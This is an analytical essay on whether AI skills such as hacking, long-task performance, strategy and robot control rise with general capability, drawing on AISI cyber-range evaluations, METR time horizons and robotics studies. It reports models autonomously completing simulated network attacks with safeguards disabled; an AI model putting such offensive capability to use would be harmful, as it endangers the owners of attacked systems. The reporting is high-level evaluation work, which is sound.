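Small, steady gains can't easily explain a change from never completing the attack to always completing it. Suppose that GPT-5.6 Sol's true chance of completing it was 10% and GPT-6 Astra's was 90%. By the formula above, failures per step would have to fall by a factor of about 20, however many steps there are. The two models are only four points apart on the ECI, and by the same rough conversion, a four-point gain would cut failures per step by less than half. Either hacking skill rose much faster than general capability between these two models, or the network contained a particular problem that only the newer models could solve.

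AISI's description supports the second possibility. The successful models formed hypotheses about the systems, designed experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen on any earlier range. This ability to do original research may be quite general. If so, the threshold depends on solving a single hard problem rather than on the length of the attack, and the ECI would be a poor guide to when a model crosses it.

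Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists important limits on the result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, one standard security feature was off for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

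The range can now distinguish the two successful models only by speed and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6.2 Astra is also one of the two models at the top of the ECI, as one would expect if hacking skill and general capability rise together. Yet *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of those two models met the standard expected of an employee on Epoch AI's own work tasks. Most office work lacks the clear goal and definite end of breaking into a simulated network.

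### What developers' thresholds add

AI developers set cyber thresholds, levels of hacking ability at which a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. OpenAI has a High threshold and a more serious Critical one. Patience (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to cross the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

The next release is more informative about whether skills rise together. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's assessment that both models reach Critical in cybersecurity and High, a less serious level, in biology and chemistry. Astra also reaches High in AI self-improvement, but Sol does not, despite its Critical rating for hacking.

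This profile is uneven, but the levels have no common unit, so Critical in one field may be easier to reach than High in another. Each threshold partly reflects a decision about risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that firms must also weigh a model's benefits to defenders, since attackers and defenders use many of the same skills. OpenAI's levels still show which risks the company thinks have arrived first.

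### How far open-weight models trail

If hacking skill simply followed general capability, developers who lag in one should lag by the same amount in the other. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* allows a rough comparison. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on the narrow tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the 32-step range, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

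Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months in general capability, which matches their lag on narrow hacking tasks and is shorter than their lag on the cyber range. AISI considers its range results the weaker evidence because it has few ranges and can't tell whether open-weight models get stuck there from a lack of hacking skill or from trouble keeping track of long tasks. The four-month estimate may also be too low, since Epoch AI has some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to the usual benchmarks. The difference of up to three months between the general and range estimates is therefore weak evidence that open-weight models lag further in hacking than in general capability.

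Measuring the gap in months is also misleading when progress is uneven. GLM-5.2 matched models from just before the April 2026 jump, so its skill was further behind the frontier than "four months" suggests. AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its figures whether open models would make the same jump.

Kimi K3 was released in July 2026 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American governments' testing centres, found that it was significantly worse at hacking than the most recent leading models, though still the best open-weight model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, as a possible reason for the gap. A model trained this way would learn least about subjects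 on which the stronger model refuses to answer, such as hacking. It could then score well on general benchmarks but remain mediocre at hacking until its developer trained that skill directly.

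## Whether planning and long tasks follow general capability

An attack on a simulated network takes dozens of steps, so it tests both hacking skill and the ability to keep a long task going. People call that ability planning, but they also use the word for solving formal planning problems, which have a complete set of rules and a fixed goal, and for strategy, which means reaching a goal while people or AI systems with goals of their own get in the way. A model could be good at one of these and poor at the others. Performance on long tasks is the easiest of the three to compare with general capability, because METR has measured it for many models in the same unit.

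### Formal planning problems

A formal planning problem consists of a starting situation, a list of allowed actions and a goal. For example, a robot arm has to rearrange stacks of blocks, moving one block at a time and only from the top of a stack. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of 20 steps, too many to try them all. But a program can quickly check a proposed plan by simulating the steps and checking whether the blocks end up where they should.

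Developers can train models on these planning problems with reinforcement learning because the plans are easy to check, so a high score may reflect that training. A model that codes well can also write a search program to find the plan, in which case the test mostly measures coding.

Cheng and colleagues' training experiments included a task of this kind called BoxNet, in which robot arms on a grid pass coloured boxes along to their targets. Mathematics training raised Qwen's success rate but lowered Gemma's, so better mathematics doesn't automatically bring better formal planning, at least in small models. Two models are too few to show how closely planning scores follow general scores across the field.

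### How METR measures long tasks

METR's time horizon works like AISI's for hacking, except that its main figure uses a success rate of 50% instead of 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR has more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to do the task and averages the successful times. For the others, it relies on experts' estimates or on times from its own quality checks. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

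chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂h − log₂t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's tasks β averages about 0.6. A model with a two-hour horizon would then complete 77% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 24 minutes.

The horizon measures task difficulty, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. The human times come from people new to the task, like a freelancer in the first week of a job. An engineer who already knew the code would often need far less time.

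A model's 50% success rate at its time horizon is an average across tasks, some of which it completes much more reliably than others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Many of its failures therefore came from a specific thing it couldn't do rather than from random slips that accumulate over a long task.

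According to METR (2026), the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and faster towards the end of that period. The newest values are very uncertain. The journalist Timothy B. Lee reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving little evidence of where its limit was. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

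METR has since added much longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, which is still within the earlier interval for Opus 4.6, so comparing these two models alone would give little evidence of how fast the horizon is growing.

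### Predicting the horizon from the general index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, tested whether the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) could predict time horizons. Only about 26 models had both a general capability score and a time horizon. The paper fitted a straight line between general capability and the logarithm of the horizon using about 60% of these models, and kept the rest for checking. General capability explained 85% of the variance (a correlation of 0.92).

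The index predicted horizons better than most single benchmarks. Twenty of the 38 benchmarks had too few models in common with METR to try. Among the other 18, the median share of variance explained was 62%. SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, did worse than guessing the average, although METR's own tasks are mostly about software. (With so few models in common, that could be bad luck.)

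The fitted formula is

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

where C is general capability on the paper's own scale. It comes close to METR's estimates as Lee lists them:

| Model | C | Horizon from the formula | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 hours | 3 hours |

Some of this agreement is automatic, because the researchers fitted the formula to models like these. GPT-6 Astra is a better test, since it came out long afterwards. It scores 16 points above GPT-5 on the ECI, so at about five points per doubling, its horizon should be 3.2 doublings longer, or about 28 hours. The reported horizon of a working week is roughly half a doubling longer than that, which is two or three months of progress at the usual pace. METR used different tasks for the two models, so the comparison is loose, but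 the ECI evidently predicted Astra's horizon fairly well.

Predicting which of two current models is better at long tasks is harder because, as Epoch AI warned, the wide range of release dates inflates the correlation. If models from the same few months vary only 40% as much in general capability as the full set, the formula for range restriction implies that the correlation would fall from 0.92 to 0.69, and general capability would explain less than half the variance. The ECI also contains ten benchmarks for coding and machine learning, so part of the correlation comes from coding scores predicting performance on other coding tasks.

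### Other kinds of work

Software could be a special case. In July 2025 METR estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks in other fields, which it describes in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025):

| Kind of task | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or a website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
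| Tesla's self-driving software | Not comparable | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful value | None |

The levels differ greatly, but the rates of growth are fairly similar, except in driving. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind mathematics and programming. A model's general score would have predicted the growth in computer use well but its level very badly. Tesla's driving system is a separate product with its own training, so its slow progress doesn't show that one skill of a general-purpose model lagged behind the others.

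Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain the low level for computer use. OSWorld, the paper that introduced one of the two benchmarks, found that they were involved in 75% of the failures it examined. If they were the cause, a developer who fixed the clicking could have raised the horizon sharply without making the model any better at planning.

METR's estimates are rough. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, so METR had to assume β was 0.6, as on its own tasks. It also had to estimate many of the human times. METR still refers readers to this study for other fields, and expects horizons across all paid work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

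Time horizons make sense only where tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, which is mostly not the case for questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on clips of under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. The decline is slow because a question about a long video may depend on only a few scenes, and extrapolating it would give a "horizon" of more than 1,000 minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) raises the same problem for comparisons between two models. If human time doesn't predict AI success on tasks that fall between the two models' horizons, even a large gap between those horizons is weak evidence about their abilities.

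### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Benchmark tasks are less messy than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of the differences: a program scores every task, and few tasks involve scarce resources or penalize mistakes. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI reports how often coding agents complete its researchers' own tasks. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

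Naam reads such data differently. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also argues that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply.

Much of this dispute comes down to the choice of success rate. METR's curve, fitted to OpenAI's two task lengths (taken as 2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives:

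| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew by 1.4 doublings in seven months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The ECI's usual growth of 14 points a year would predict about 1.6 doublings over the same period, so the agents' progress on real research roughly kept pace with general capability at the 50% success rate.

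These figures are rough because two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% horizon lies far below both. If October's 35% were really 33%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and if it were 37%, the horizon would be 10 minutes. The 50% horizon would barely change in either case. The slow growth at 80% is therefore much less certain than the fast growth at 50%.

If the pattern is real, agents are getting better at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable on short ones. One cause could be failures unrelated to task length. If one request in ten is too ambiguous for anyone to carry out, or depends on a broken tool, no agent can succeed more than 90% of the time, however short the tasks are. Naam has already adjusted his figure for OpenAI upwards to allow for this.

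The gap in level is harder to explain away. METR's times come from people without much context, and Naam accepts that experts in their own field may be up to ten times faster, but that would still leave a gap of three or four times. The 80% success figure is also more relevant than the 50% one for a plan that has to work. Marcus similarly objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the 50% success rate in METR's chart is a low bar.

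Agents' success also depends on the kind of work. They completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The figures don't control for length, and monitoring tasks may be shorter. But the gap between monitoring and the other two kinds of work is much larger than the 11 points between OpenAI's two length groups in October. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. The real gains are larger than the figures suggest if researchers now delegate harder work, and smaller if they have learned which tasks agents do well.

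A successful task may still have needed human help. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, il tirocinante di ricerca AI è realtà*, which covers OpenAI's earlier September report, says that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks required at least one correction from a person.

### Long projects with a measurable result

METR has also tested six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, an open-ended problem with a precise score. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each 1% of extra speed takes people about $2,500 worth of work, though METR considers that figure very uncertain. METR gave the models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026.

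GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR then calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The results ranged from zero to $3,300, so above a few thousand dollars, spending the money on people would still achieve more. The newer models did better, which is consistent with this skill rising with general capability, but six models are too few for a useful correlation.

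Models seem to do better on programming projects with a clear target. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, agents work alone, sometimes for weeks, to rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. Bogaart and colleagues reported a best score of 56% in July 2026.

### Deciding what to work on

All of these tasks come with a goal, but Bostrom's strategist also has to choose intermediate goals, drop the ones that aren't working and notice when the situation has changed. The speedrun gives some idea of how much this matters, since two leading contributors told METR in interviews that they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

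METR's November report included tests of this kind of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such work rarely gives the quick, automatic feedback that suits reinforcement learning.

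This is probably a case of a skill lagging behind the general score. But since every model failed, the test can't show whether judgment rises with general capability. If METR's staff had also ranked the designs, rather than only accepting or rejecting them, the ranking might have followed the ECI closely even though every design was useless.

Practice inside OpenAI points the same way. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that researchers used agents more at every stage of their work between January and August 2026, but rarely for high-level planning. This is weak evidence of what agents can do, since people may prefer to keep the most interesting decisions for themselves. In interviews for the later report, OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.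 But some who worked on the initial training said they had developed solutions with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas.

### Strategy against an opponent

None of the tasks in METR's original suite involved another agent, and METR acknowledged that competing or coordinating with others would probably make the tasks harder. Adding an opponent would also undermine the time horizon as a measure of difficulty, because a chess game against a beginner can last as long as one against a grandmaster.

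Elo ratings avoid this problem. In the usual formula, a player rated d points above the opponent can expect a score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. But if every model in a tournament improves by the same amount, all the differences stay the same and so do the ratings. Comparing strategy with the ECI over several years would require opponents that don't change, such as a fixed set of older models or people of known strength. A model could still learn the habits of a fixed opponent and beat it without becoming a better strategist in general.

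The main benchmark tables leave out contests of strategy, so we can't tell from them how strongly strategic skill correlates with general capability. Strong play in one game wouldn't settle the question either, because a developer can train that skill separately from everything else, as AlphaGo showed.

EBR-bench uses a cooperative board game, Earthborne Rangers, so it doesn't test whether a model can outwit an opponent. But the models' failure to improve over repeated games would matter in a contest too. Someone who plays the same opponent many times wins partly by noticing what that opponent tends to do, so a model that starts at a decent level and doesn't learn would lose its advantage to a person who does.

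Negotiation, business and politics also depend on persuasion and on guessing what other people want. More capable models tend to do better at rational persuasion, and reasoning models did better on Zhou and colleagues' questions about other people's beliefs. Strategy in these settings therefore probably improves at least somewhat with general capability. How much advantage that brings depends on who is on the other side. If every company's negotiating agent improves at the same rate, none gains an advantage over the others, but all gain one over a person who negotiates without an agent.

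## Whether physical skill follows general capability

A language model can get a phone charger into a socket in three ways. It can control a robot's arms directly, write or supervise the software that controls them, or tell a person what to do. Instructing a person depends mostly on knowledge and clear writing, which benchmarks cover well. Controlling the arms directly also takes fast, precise reactions to camera images. How closely physical skill follows general capability could therefore depend on which method the model uses.

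### Turning a language model into a robot policy

A robot policy is a program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Many recent policies start from a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text and normally answers in words. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a simple way to turn such a model into a policy. They add an extra symbol to the model's input, after the image and an instruction such as "pick up cube". A new network, which adds less than 1% to the model's parameters, converts the model's internal representation of that symbol into the arm's next few movements.

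The model then learns from demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing the task correctly. For each recorded moment, the training calculates

error = error in the arm's position + error in opening or closing the gripper

and adjusts the whole model to make the average error smaller. The model learns to copy the recorded movements, and nothing in this procedure rewards it for completing the task.

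### Nine base models in three simulators

Zhang and colleagues converted nine models in this way to find out whether a better base model makes a better robot. They used the same robot data for every model and tested the policies in three simulators. In Calvin, the robot gets five instructions in a row, and the score is the average number it completes. SimplerEnv has four short tabletop tasks, and Libero has ten longer ones. These are five of the nine models:

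| Base model | Parameters (billions) | Calvin (out of 5) | SimplerEnv | Libero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.1 | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| PaliGemma 2 | 3.0 | 3.41 | 57.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.8 | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31.1 | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |

Across all nine models, the base model's general score correlated with robot performance at 0.84 on Calvin (95% interval 0.39 to 0.97), −0.36 on SimplerEnv (−0.83 to 0.40) and −0.19 on Libero (−0.76 to 0.54). The intervals are very wide because there are so few models. A true correlation of about 0.4 would lie inside all three, though only just for Calvin and SimplerEnv.

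Even the high correlation for Calvin mostly reflects a gap between two groups of models. The six Qwen models scored between 3.86 and 4.14, and the other three scored between 3.10 and 3.51. One of the smallest Qwen models scored highest. The general scores also aren't strictly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues averaged 18 benchmarks for the Qwen models but had to use a few specialized tests for the others and lower those results.

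General training still matters a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues started from random parameters instead of a trained model, one Qwen model's Calvin score fell from 4.06 to 1.77. A robot policy evidently needs a base model that already understands images and text, but among models that do, general scores poorly predicted which would make the best robot policy.

More training on questions about robots didn't help. One set of questions, about real robot recordings, improved a model's score on similar questions by 60% but slightly lowered its Calvin score, from 3.86 to 3.76. Training on the movements themselves worked better. When the part of the model that processes images learned from recorded actions and then stayed fixed, success on SimplerEnv rose from 27.6% to 45.7%. (*RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) does credit robot questions with an important role in its own system, so the choice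 of questions may matter.)

These results favour the measurement view, because a model's score on questions about physical tasks did little to predict how well it performed them. But the evidence is thin. Testing nine models in three simulators gave 27 scores, whereas Zeng and Papailiopoulos had 2,604 for text and computer benchmarks. The 27 scores also come entirely from simulations.

A smaller comparison on real robots also gave mixed results. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) tested three base models, and the bigger ones weren't consistently better. Gemma 4 did well on the more structured tasks, but only PaliGemma 2 ever folded a shirt.

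### A base model with 552 billion parameters

The best evidence that a stronger base model helps comes from Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*. They compared base models with between 2 billion and 552 billion parameters, far beyond the range in *VLM4VLA*. They left the base models unchanged and trained only the part that produces movements, using the same demonstrations for each. The table gives success rates on two groups of simulated Libero tasks, for the smallest and largest models:

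| Demonstrations per task | Goal tasks, 2B | Goal tasks, 552B | Long tasks, 2B | Long tasks, 552B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.4% | 77.4% | 24.0% | 62.2% |
| 10 | 55.0% | 87.8% | 56.0% | 75.0% |
| 25 | 85.2% | 97.6% | 69.6% | 84.6% |
| 50 | 85.6% | 95.4% | 82.4% | 86.8% |

The base model matters less as the amount of robot data increases. On the long tasks, going from five to 50 demonstrations added 58 points to the small model's success rate. Switching to the large model added 38 points with five demonstrations but only 4 with 50. General capability seems to help here mainly by letting the robot learn from fewer demonstrations, an ability that Chollet wanted to measure separately from skill.

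The pattern didn't hold in RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchens, where the large model's lead over the best smaller one grew from about 5 points with 30 demonstrations to about 9 with 100.

Size may not be the only reason for the lead. Base models with 2 billion and 32 billion parameters did about equally well in RoboCasa, and only the largest model did better. That model is from a different developer, uses a different type of network and received 568 tokens of input per observation instead of 212, so it may have had a more detailed view of the scene.

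Yu and colleagues also had a real two-armed robot pick up a charger, pass it from one hand to the other and plug it in. In this test they included the base model of π0.5, a robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence that is smaller than the 552-billion-parameter model but was trained on a large amount of robot data.

| Base model | Usual starting positions | Unfamiliar positions |
|---|---|---|
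| 2 billion parameters | 4 of 10 | 5 of 15 |
| π0.5 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 15 |
| 552 billion parameters | 9 of 10 | 8 of 15 |

All the failures from the usual positions came while inserting the plug, which takes the most precision. A gap as large as that between 4 and 9 successes would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and the gap between 8 and 9 is too small to show a difference. The large model's result favours the single-ability view, since its advantage came from training that had little to do with robots. But π0.5 did almost as well after practice on robots, which fits the separate-skills view.

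Other work also finds large gains from robot data. In *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (2026), a policy whose base model had first trained on compressed descriptions of movements succeeded in 85% of real-arm trials after 10,000 training steps. Without that earlier training, the policy succeeded in only 76% of trials after 40,000 steps.

### GPT-6 Astra at the controls

Since September 2026, several groups have had GPT-6 Astra write out a robot's movements directly as numbers. It can estimate depth, learn simple movements from examples in its instructions and correct itself using touch sensors, according to *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026). *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that the model beat existing methods by substantial margins, but that its success depended heavily on the task. The usual limits on the number of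 steps also understated its ability, because it can often notice a failed movement and try again.

*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) tested the model in six areas. It did best at navigation, where it followed route instructions successfully 92% of the time and found a requested object 82% of the time, often after long detours. It had trouble coordinating the fingers of a robot hand. For tasks with a simple gripper, the team paired it with π0.5, and the pair succeeded in 48% of attempts at a set of difficult tasks.

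Speed is a serious limitation. A simulated humanoid needed 250 calls to Astra to walk for 30 seconds. The calls averaged 40 seconds each, so the simulation had to be paused for a total of 2 hours and 46 minutes. A real robot would have fallen over long before the first answer arrived. The 552-billion-parameter policy in *ScaleVLA* doesn't reason in text, so it took only about a fifth of a second to produce each group of movements in RoboCasa.

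The fact that a general-purpose model can control robots at all is some evidence for the single-ability view. But outsiders don't know how much robot data OpenAI used in training, and testing one model can't show whether physical skill rises with general capability. Showing that would require running the same tests on weaker models, including earlier GPT releases. Astra's uneven results fit the separate-skills view better, since navigation needs far less precise control than moving fingers does.

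### Programming a robot dog

Once a model has written a control program for a robot, the program can run without waiting for the model, which avoids much of the delay. Programming a robot also relies on coding, a skill that developers train models heavily in.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much Claude helps people program robots. In August 2025, eight Anthropic employees with little experience of robots tried to program four-legged robots to fetch a beach ball. Four of them, chosen at random, could use Claude, and the other four had only the internet. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

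Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude rejected the easiest method because of misleading information online, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint. But once connected, that team wrote its control program faster than the team with Claude. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball by itself. There was only one team in each condition, so the difference in times could also be largely due to who was on each team.

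Before the experiment, the organisers had checked whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the work alone, and it couldn't even connect to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in the laptop and approved commands, but the model did the rest. These are the total times for the four tasks that both human teams had completed:

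| Who did the work | Total time |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

This is one of the few comparisons of physical skill within a single model line, and the gain is very large. Ilie and colleagues add that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics. Anthropic is in a position to know this as the developer, so the comparison is better evidence for the single-ability view than outside tests of Astra. But the comparison covers only two releases, and the human times come from beginners.

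The four tasks were also mostly software work, such as reading data from a camera and writing a control program. Opus 4.7 moved the robot behind the ball but still couldn't control the push well enough to bring the ball back, which some of the human volunteers had learned to do with a hand-held controller. So the results show that a skill close to coding improved along with coding, but they give much less reason to expect the same of precise movement.

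A model can also program a robot faster if it has information about that particular robot. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026), Astra programmed a simulated robot to press a lift button. A full description of the robot's shape and cameras cut the average time by 57%, and a record of earlier successful movements cut it by 69%. In 12 trials on a real robot, descriptions and experience from the simulation each cut the time by about half. General capability therefore didn't supply everything Astra needed, but the missing information could be added to its instructions without further training.

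### Beginners in a biology laboratory

A model that instructs a person needs no robot, because the person has eyes and hands. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this route in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, participants worked on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and leading language models, and half could use the internet without language models.

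| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval is 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have reduced success somewhat or more than doubled it. People with language models also tended to get further through each procedure, even when they didn't finish.

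The models of the time already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, yet they gave beginners little measurable help, which favours the measurement view. The beginners may not have known what to ask or when an answer was wrong, and the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, presumably because handling cells is easier to copy from a video than from a written description.

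The trial ran from June to August 2025 and used that summer's models, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added near the end. Its result is weak evidence of how much a model from late 2026 would help. The trial also can't show a trend, because it combined all these models into one condition and so gives only one data point, compared with thousands from the text benchmarks.

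Measuring the trend would require repeating the trial with newer models, which would be expensive because completion rates are so low. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. Counting the steps each person completes would probably require fewer people, because nearly everyone completes some.
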